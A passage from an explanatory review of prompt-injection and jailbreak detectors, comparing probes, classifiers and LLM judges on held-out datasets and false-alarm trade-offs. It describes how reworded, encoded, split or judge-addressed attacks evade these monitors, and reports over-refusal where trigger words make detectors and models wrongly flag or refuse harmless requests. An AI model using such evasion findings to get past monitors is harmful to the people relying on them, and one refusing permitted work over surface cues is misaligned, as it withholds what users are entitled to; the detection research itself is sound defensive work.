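| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because any one of hundreds of thousands of scores can trigger one. The moving-average probe, a type Anthropic had proposed, flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts, and one of the Google team's own variants flagged 82%. The ten-token version avoided this problem even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

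Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a judge, using two thresholds. The probe alone classifies prompts it scores very low or very high, and the rest go to the judge. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade formula implies that only about 2% of prompts went to the judge. Error was lowest when 8% did. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

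Low cost makes it practical to screen everything, but both the probes and the judge handled disguised attacks poorly. When another model rewrote the harmful requests to hide their purpose, the ten-token probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

### Other ways to avoid repeating work

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a linear probe and stops there if the score is clearly high or low. If the score is uncertain, the method adds terms for interactions between pairs of activations, then between larger groups. On some models and some kinds of harmful prompt, the added terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over the linear probe. Stopping early on easy cases gave about the same accuracy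 as computing every term. The method doesn't need a second language model, but it averages activations over the whole prompt, so it may share the simple probe's trouble with long texts.

Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are already stored in the KV cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. The assessment comes after the response, so it can alert human reviewers but can't stop the response it assesses.

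### Who can use a probe

Like Rennervate, a probe needs access to the protected model's internal activations. Anthropic can run a probe on Claude and Google can run one on Gemini, but a developer who pays to use either model can't add one. That developer could instead probe a smaller open model, much as PISanitizer reads the attention of a helper model, but this would require a full pass through the smaller model, which is the extra computation a probe is meant to avoid. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company must train a new one for each new model, whereas a separate classifier can stay in place when the model behind it changes.

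Model providers can offer this kind of screening to their customers, and Anthropic already does so for injections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "prompt-injection probe" that scans web pages, files and other tool outputs before Claude Code reads them, and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

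## Detectors tested on datasets they were not trained on

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test texts that resemble the training texts. For example, Reflex-Guard's harmful training prompts all came from one collection and its harmless ones from another, and a real attack may resemble neither. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much accuracy a detector loses on a collection it was not trained on.

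### Two ways to split the data

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher pools and shuffles all the data, then divides it into equal parts, usually five. The researcher trains the detector on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. The detector is never tested on a text it trained on, but it has trained on other texts from the same collection.

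In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

Suppose a benchmark combines three datasets of 1,000 texts each:

- ordinary office emails, all harmless
- jailbreaks written as role-play, all attacks
- emails with planted instructions, all attacks, and all laid out with the labels "Subject" and "Body"

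In five-fold cross-validation, the detector trains on about 800 texts from each dataset and faces about 200 from each in the test. It can classify all 600 correctly by learning that role-play and labelled emails are attacks and that other emails are harmless. Now set the third dataset aside. The detector trains only on harmless emails and role-play jailbreaks, so it may learn that emails are harmless and miss all 1,000 planted instructions. It couldn't recognize an injection in either test, but cross-validation gave it a perfect score. (A real benchmark needs more datasets than this, because setting the office emails aside would leave nothing harmless to train on.)

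Machine-learning researchers used this kind of test in other fields before Fomin applied it to attack detectors. Some developers now run it routinely, including Goehausen and Sousa (2026, *Gate AI*), who make it one of the checks on each release of their detector.

### Results on 18 datasets

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" here covers indirect injections, jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets for the main test, which left 17. Eleven of these contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector can classify their texts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from.

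The detector was an activation probe that applied logistic regression at the end of the user's message. Fomin built probes for four language models.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

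With the Llama model, the probe ranked a random attack below a random harmless text 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar datasets, or 22 times as often. (The two AUCs printed for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.)

Part of the drop may come from the way Fomin pooled the results. Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and the AUC compares scores from all 17. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both rank their own texts well. The best threshold did vary widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. An operator would face the same problem, though, because they can't choose the best threshold for attacks that haven't arrived yet.

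Accuracy on single datasets doesn't depend on pooling. Six datasets have an official test set, which allows a direct comparison between a probe trained on the same source and one that was not.

| Dataset | Content | Trained on the same source | Source held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
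| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The Enron result matters most for an email assistant. A probe not trained on these emails flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for one that was. The gap also appears outside single-label datasets, averaging 12.5 points across five that mix attacks with harmless texts.

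Performance on a new dataset was hard to predict even from performance on similar ones. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin then ran a harder test, holding out all the datasets for one type of attack at once. When the training data contained no harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on indirect injections barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on other indirect injection datasets had apparently done little to help the probe classify the held-out one.

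### How much the activations reveal about the source

Fomin tested whether a probe could recognize datasets by training a separate classifier to name the one each text came from. Using the output of a sparse autoencoder, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its designers intend each feature to stand for one concept. A classifier that used the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time.

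A detector may or may not use this information. Fomin's retention measure estimates how far a feature's weight in the detector depends on one dataset:

r = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets *i*, of (weight when trained without *i*) ÷ (weight when trained on everything)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the detector trains on three datasets. Its weight is 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.8 without the second and 0.2 without the third. Its retention is 0.2 ÷ 2.0 = 0.1, so nearly all its influence came from the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

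By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama count ranges from 7 to 28 for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7. Eight of the 14 were not much more common in attacks than in harmless texts, so a simple frequency check would have exposed them. The other six were more common in attacks and looked like real warning signs, but one of them lost 97% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

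Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so many weaker ones may carry the same information about the source. The experiment shows that these 14 features aren't the whole cause of the drop in accuracy, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause it. How much of the drop comes from recognizing datasets remains unknown.

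### Seven remedies, and changes to the training data

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
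| Weight texts in inverse proportion to the size of their dataset | −1.0 points |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts within datasets | 0.0 points |
| Ignore the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 points |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are much smaller than the accuracy gaps of up to 25 points. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and the first gave unstable results from run to run.

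The second remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, also failed. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions caused a loss of only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also help to identify attacks.

Changing the training data looks more promising than changing the classifier. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that monitor agents in AgentDojo. They built a classifier that had no access to the content and used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It still reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, because AgentDojo's attacks arrive at predictable points and make the text longer.

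Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of harmless counterpart to the probe's training data: the same point in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows medians over six models, with the same type of classifier and the default threshold.

| Flagged by the probe | Familiar applications, before | Familiar applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
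|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Attack as plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The added examples removed most false alarms, even in applications the probe was not trained on. But in those applications, the probe missed many more attacks that had no special formatting. The method also requires a researcher to identify the shortcut first, and Kale and Vishwanath tested it only on AgentDojo.

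A few examples of a new attack may help a detector more than many examples of old ones. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned the network behind several popular detectors and got 100% accuracy on a random split. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when Akhi left three attack types out of the training data. Adding 24 examples of two missing types raised performance on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi generated the prompts from templates, so the 24 examples probably resembled the test attacks more closely than early samples of a real attack would resemble later ones.

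Developers then have to decide which data to add. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (LeVi, David and Fomin, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to choose among candidate datasets. The method picked the most useful one 94.7% of the time.

### Off-the-shelf detectors

Fomin also ran five existing detectors on the benchmark, using the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 and, as the LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B with a short instruction. The last two rows show Fomin's own probe at two thresholds, always tested on datasets left out of its training.

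| Detector | Indirect injections | Jailbreaks | Secret extraction | Harmful requests | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 28.9% | 15.2% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| LLM judge | 7.1% | 60.0% | 31.8% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| Protect AI | 8.0% | 73.6% | 100% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Probe, default threshold | 66.7% | 71.2% | 79.2% | 69.7% | 6.8% |
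| Probe, strict threshold | 20.5% | 20.4% | 11.5% | 45.8% | 0.4% |

The Deepset detector catches nearly all injections because it flags nearly every text, including 82.4% of the harmless texts in Fomin's data. Akhi found the same problem on different data, where the same company's detector flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

Some of the other low figures reflect the detectors' intended purposes. Llama Guard screens for harmful content, so its 97.4% on harmful requests is the fair measure of its performance. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, which many indirect injections don't contain.

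At a 0.4% FPR, the table shows that Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%. This contradicts Fomin's claim that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at the same FPR. The probe does clearly beat Llama Guard and the judge at their higher FPRs.

The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11.0% at a 1.4% FPR to 93.0% at an 18.9% FPR. The version with the highest recall flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. The best version that an operator could plausibly use caught 46.0% at a 3.5% FPR.

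### The same detectors on an agent's tool outputs

Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 out of the tests on tool outputs because it has no way to represent the definitions of an agent's tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, 14 other detectors and two LLM judges on tool outputs given as text. To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any output that had changed as injected.

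The first three columns of figures give recall at a 1% FPR. The last gives false alarms at the default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0% |
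| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

A team choosing a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated. PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its public training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's test were among those inputs, but the same generator produced both.

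PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was not trained on any of the benchmarks, but its training data included instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks.

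False alarm rates were more predictable than recall. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. One blocked output can end a task, and the Protect AI detector would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. An operator can measure its detector's false alarm rate before deployment by replaying harmless tasks, without collecting attacks.

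### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Applications often treat a detector's score as a measure of confidence, so a prompt that scores 0.01 seems safer than one that scores 0.4. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether that holds for new kinds of attack. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then kept that threshold fixed and changed the attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

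| Attack | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Instructions planted in documents, with no harmful content | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |

Biswas measured the severity of the misses as the average of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the attack score of a missed attack. Severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and attack with enough misses to measure, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

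The thresholds partly guarantee this result. Prompt Guard 2's larger version had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed must have scored below that and had a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks averaged a factor of two to thirty below the thresholds, so they were not borderline cases.

Misses like these are a problem for any system that gives a second check only to texts the first detector is unsure about. In Google's two-threshold cascade, for example, an attack that the probe scored near zero would never reach the judge.

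The usual measure of calibration can hide the problem. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the texts scored 0.1 are attacks. To compute the standard calibration error, researchers group texts by score and average the differences between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, giving larger groups more weight. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low error of 0.062 overall, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone.

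The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every text a score of zero would catch no attacks, but its error would be 60 ÷ 838, or 0.072, so an error of 0.062 is only a slight improvement. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, the all-zero detector's error would be even lower.

### Why the judge failed differently

The judge in this test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, missed 80.5% of the planted instructions that had no harmful content, more than two of the three small detectors did. But its AUC on them was 0.909, compared with 0.424 for Protect AI and 0.625 and 0.585 for the two versions of Prompt Guard 2. The judge usually scored these attacks above harmless documents, but most of both scored below the fixed threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so an operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks.

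The small detectors missed 96% to 100% of the attacks even when Biswas reset their thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents in this test. Their scores respond mainly to harmful or attack-like wording. Protect AI's average score for harmlessly worded instructions was 0.52 when the instructions stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document.

A new threshold is less certain to make the judge effective. Liu built a judge on the same Qwen model and set its threshold on BIPIA's own harmless texts, but it caught only 14.9% of attacks at a 1% FPR. However, the two tests used different instructions for the judge, and Biswas excluded BIPIA's most innocuous planted tasks, such as recommending a book, reasoning that a detector may be right to pass them.

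Text addressed to the judge can also mislead it, because the judge follows instructions. In a separate test, such text raised its miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same text made the larger Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI catch more attacks, because its wording resembled an attack.

Many of the attacks that the detectors missed worked. Biswas ran the planted instructions on a small Qwen model with no other defense, and 41% succeeded. Protect AI's detector had missed 64% of the successful attacks, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% and 97%. These tests used only 210 planted attacks, in documents much shorter than most real emails.

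### What fixed tests leave out

All these tests use attacks written before the test began. Holding out a dataset makes its attacks unfamiliar to the detector, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to defeat that detector. This is true even of the LLMail dataset, whose attacks were written to get past the defenses in a contest, when a researcher replays it against a new defense. Fomin therefore warns that a small gap between the two kinds of test doesn't guarantee safety, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses. Liu treats the recall figures for agents as upper bounds for the same reason.

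Recall on a fixed test also measures single attempts, while an attacker can keep trying. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. When Biswas used a language model to reword 91 injections, the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, although only 15.4% of the attacks both got past it and still worked.

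## PIDS-Bench: missed attacks against false alarms

A developer whose detector misses new attacks can lower its threshold or train it on examples of them. Either change makes the detector flag more text, some of it harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off in seven detectors. The best had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. One detector in the study gave an attack score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that would resist manipulation.

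### What 24 training examples changed

Akhi's November 2026 experiment shows the problem on a small scale. A fine-tuned DeBERTa detector had not been trained on disguised attacks, which encode an instruction so it no longer looks like ordinary language, or on split attacks, which divide an instruction into pieces. Adding 15 disguised and 9 split examples to its training data produced the large improvement described in the previous section. But none of the harmless prompts in that test were encoded or split, so the detector could have done well by treating any encoded or split text as an attack.

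Akhi checked this with 200 new prompts, using encodings and layouts absent from the training data. Half contained attacks and half contained harmless instructions.

| | Before the 24 examples | After | Protect AI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks flagged | 23.3% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless disguised text let through | 92.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Split attacks flagged | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
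| Harmless split text let through | 76.7% | 35.3% | 88.0% |

Retraining quadrupled the detector's recall on disguised attacks to 96.0%, but the detector also flagged 90.7% of the harmless text disguised in the same ways. It had learned to recognize the disguise rather than the attack, and its accuracy on all disguised prompts fell from 58% to 53%.

The harm from false alarms depends on the application. One that receives only plain prose might lose little by blocking all encoded text. A coding assistant constantly reads structured data and variable assignments, which are layouts that some of Akhi's split prompts also used. Akhi proposes adding harmless training examples in the same forms, but the experiment did not test this.

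### NotInject and the trigger-word explanation

A single word can mislead a detector in the same way. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether a warning can be ignored. The Protect AI detector flagged the question, and its attention weights were concentrated on the word "ignore". Li and Liu call words that are common in attacks "trigger words", and they concluded that detectors learn a shortcut from these words to the label "attack".

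To measure this, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three reviewers with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining 113 words, so any sentence that gets flagged is a false alarm. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

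| Detector | NotInject flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
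| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

Trigger words don't explain all of these errors. Prompt Guard and the Deepset detector also flagged most of the other harmless text. Jacob and colleagues noticed that the first Prompt Guard labeled even a simple greeting an "injection", and Meta's developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what researchers mean by an injection. If Li and Liu counted both labels, the 99.1% is poor evidence about trigger words. The Protect AI result is more convincing, because that detector flagged NotInject three times as often as other harmless text.

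PIGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. They first called it InjecGuard, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the new name. They trained it in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa network on public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, plus some attacks they generated.
2. They gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias.
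3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. They added these sentences to the training data and trained the detector again from the beginning.

Li and Liu also measured the effect of each addition. With only the public data, the detector caught 70.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 24.8% of NotInject. Adding 435 attacks in 17 underrepresented formats, such as emails and tables, raised recall to 76.0% but also raised false alarms to 35.7%, a milder form of the trade-off Akhi found. Adding the 1,000 harmless sentences then cut false alarms to 12.7% without lowering recall.

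That improvement may not extend far beyond NotInject. The same model wrote the harmless training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same prompt template, so the two sets are probably similar in style. PIGuard also raised many false alarms in Liu's test on agents. Li and Liu themselves warn that NotInject may understate over-defense in specialized fields such as medicine and finance.

Some newer systems raise few false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several general safety classifiers flagged between 0% and 3.5% of NotInject sentences, although one, Granite, flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. A classifier that looks for harmful content is unlikely to flag these sentences anyway, so a low rate doesn't show that it could detect injections without over-defense.

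Language models trained to resist injections have a similar bias. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one trigger token to a harmless prompt increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

Li and Liu tested each detector at a single threshold. Jacob and colleagues argue that researchers should instead compare detectors at a very low false positive rate, because attacks are rare in real traffic. A company that screens everything sent to its model needs an especially low rate, because much of that traffic is ordinary chat. Users have no reason to inject instructions against themselves, so nearly every flag there is a false alarm.

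Jacob and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that its FPR was close to a target. The table compares existing detectors with two versions of PromptShield, the detector they trained on 20,000 examples.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
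| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than PIGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield catches no attacks at a 0.05% FPR because no usable threshold gives so few false alarms.

The larger version performs better but is probably slower. Jacob and colleagues did not time it, but another 8-billion-parameter classifier was far slower than a DeBERTa-sized network in the measurements described earlier. The amount of training data also made a large difference. With 1,000 examples instead of 20,000, the larger version's recall at a 1% FPR was 62.0%.

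Part of PromptShield's lead comes from the test. Its training attacks and many of its test attacks follow the same four recipes with different wording, and the other detectors weren't trained on these recipes. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should have avoided. They did not choose the harmless test texts for their resemblance to attacks, so a low FPR here doesn't rule out over-defense.

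### How PIDS-Bench tests both errors

Shire and Kim measured both recall on attacks and false alarms on harmless look-alikes for the same detectors. They trained three detectors: a DeBERTa transformer, a smaller transformer called DistilBERT, and a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts. They also tested two published injection detectors and two safety classifiers with broader aims.

| Test | Texts | Content |
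|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 3,918 | Attacks and harmless prompts like those in training |
| Public look-alikes | 872 | Harmless prompts about security, instructions or model behavior |
| Written look-alikes | 600 | Harmless prompts composed to resemble attacks |
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Attacks with altered characters |
| New subjects | 2,000 | Medicine, law, finance and code |
| New formats | 1,998 | Attacks and harmless prompts in unfamiliar layouts |

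Another set measures recall on each type of attack. Shire and Kim published fixed versions of all the files with checksums, short codes that reveal any later change. They also kept every rewording of a prompt in the same part of the data, so a detector could not train on one version and be tested on another.

The public look-alikes come from real chatbot conversations and two collections of prompts. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, not by whether a detector flagged them. Two people independently checked whether 200 of the look-alikes were harmless and agreed on 199, so labelling errors can't explain a false alarm rate near one third.

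Here are the results, with every detector at its default threshold or at 0.5:

| Detector | F1, ordinary data | Public look-alikes flagged | Written look-alikes flagged | Disguised attacks caught | F1, new subjects | Harmless text in new formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% | 0.960 | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% | 0.889 | 78.3% |
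| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% | 0.951 | 79.2% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% | 0.910 | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0.795 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% | 0.190 | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% | 0.792 | 22.2% |

DeBERTa's false alarm rate on public look-alikes was 25 times its 1.2% rate on harmless prompts in the ordinary test. The look-alikes are a stress test, not a sample of normal traffic. If they made up 1% of an application's harmless traffic, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to its overall false alarm rate. In an assistant for security engineers, DeBERTa might block a large share of legitimate questions.

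The high recall on disguised attacks is less reassuring because the training data already included the same kinds of disguise. In the test of new formats, Shire and Kim made the harmless texts by reformatting look-alikes, so the new formats did not cause all of the over-defense. Some formats made it worse, though. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the harmless texts when they were wrapped as structured data and 91.8% when they followed an official-looking prefix.

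DistilBERT failed in opposite ways on new subjects. It caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, with few false alarms, while in legal text it caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged a quarter of the harmless passages. A lower threshold might help with code but would cause more false alarms in legal text. Neither problem is visible in the single F1 score of 0.889.

Over-defense may depend more on the choice of training data than on whether a detector is trained specifically on injections. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes it, because the two broader safety classifiers flagged fewer look-alikes than the detectors Shire and Kim trained. But those classifiers also missed more than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, and Protect AI's detector, which flagged the fewest public look-alikes, was trained on injections.

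### The threshold sweep

A high false alarm rate at one threshold might mean only that the threshold is too low. To test this, Shire and Kim trained each of their three detectors five times from different random seeds, then moved the threshold from 0 to 1. At each step they recorded F1 on the ordinary test and the share of public look-alikes flagged. They looked for any threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

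The F1 requirement limits how strict the threshold can be. Even with no false alarms, a detector needs a recall of 0.95 ÷ (2 − 0.95), or 90.5%, to reach an F1 of 0.95, so it can't qualify if it misses more than about one attack in ten.

No threshold met both conditions for any of the three detectors or any seed. With F1 at least 0.95, the lowest false alarm rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-count detector. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%, with DistilBERT.

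The distribution of scores explains why. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of all the look-alikes scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore stop only about 5% of them from being flagged. To clear the rest, an operator would have to raise the threshold into the range where real attacks score. Biswas found the opposite error in other detectors, which gave missed attacks scores near zero, so a modest change of threshold would do little about those either.

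Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Shire and Kim rescaled them to match real frequencies more closely, which roughly halved the calibration error. But rescaling kept the texts in the same order, so the look-alikes still ranked among the attacks.

An operator who accepts more missed attacks could reduce DistilBERT's false alarms on the full set of look-alikes to 5%, but the model would then catch only 78.9% of attacks in the ordinary test. Even that figure is optimistic, because Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the look-alikes' own labels.

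Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found a steeper trade-off with a simpler detector. With its threshold set to cut false alarms on NotInject to about 5%, the detector caught 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA.

### Why harmless examples helped only on similar text

Retraining can change how prompts rank by score, which a new threshold can't do. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained both transformers. These prompts resembled the written look-alikes, but none appeared in any test.

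| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written look-alikes flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public look-alikes flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary data | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

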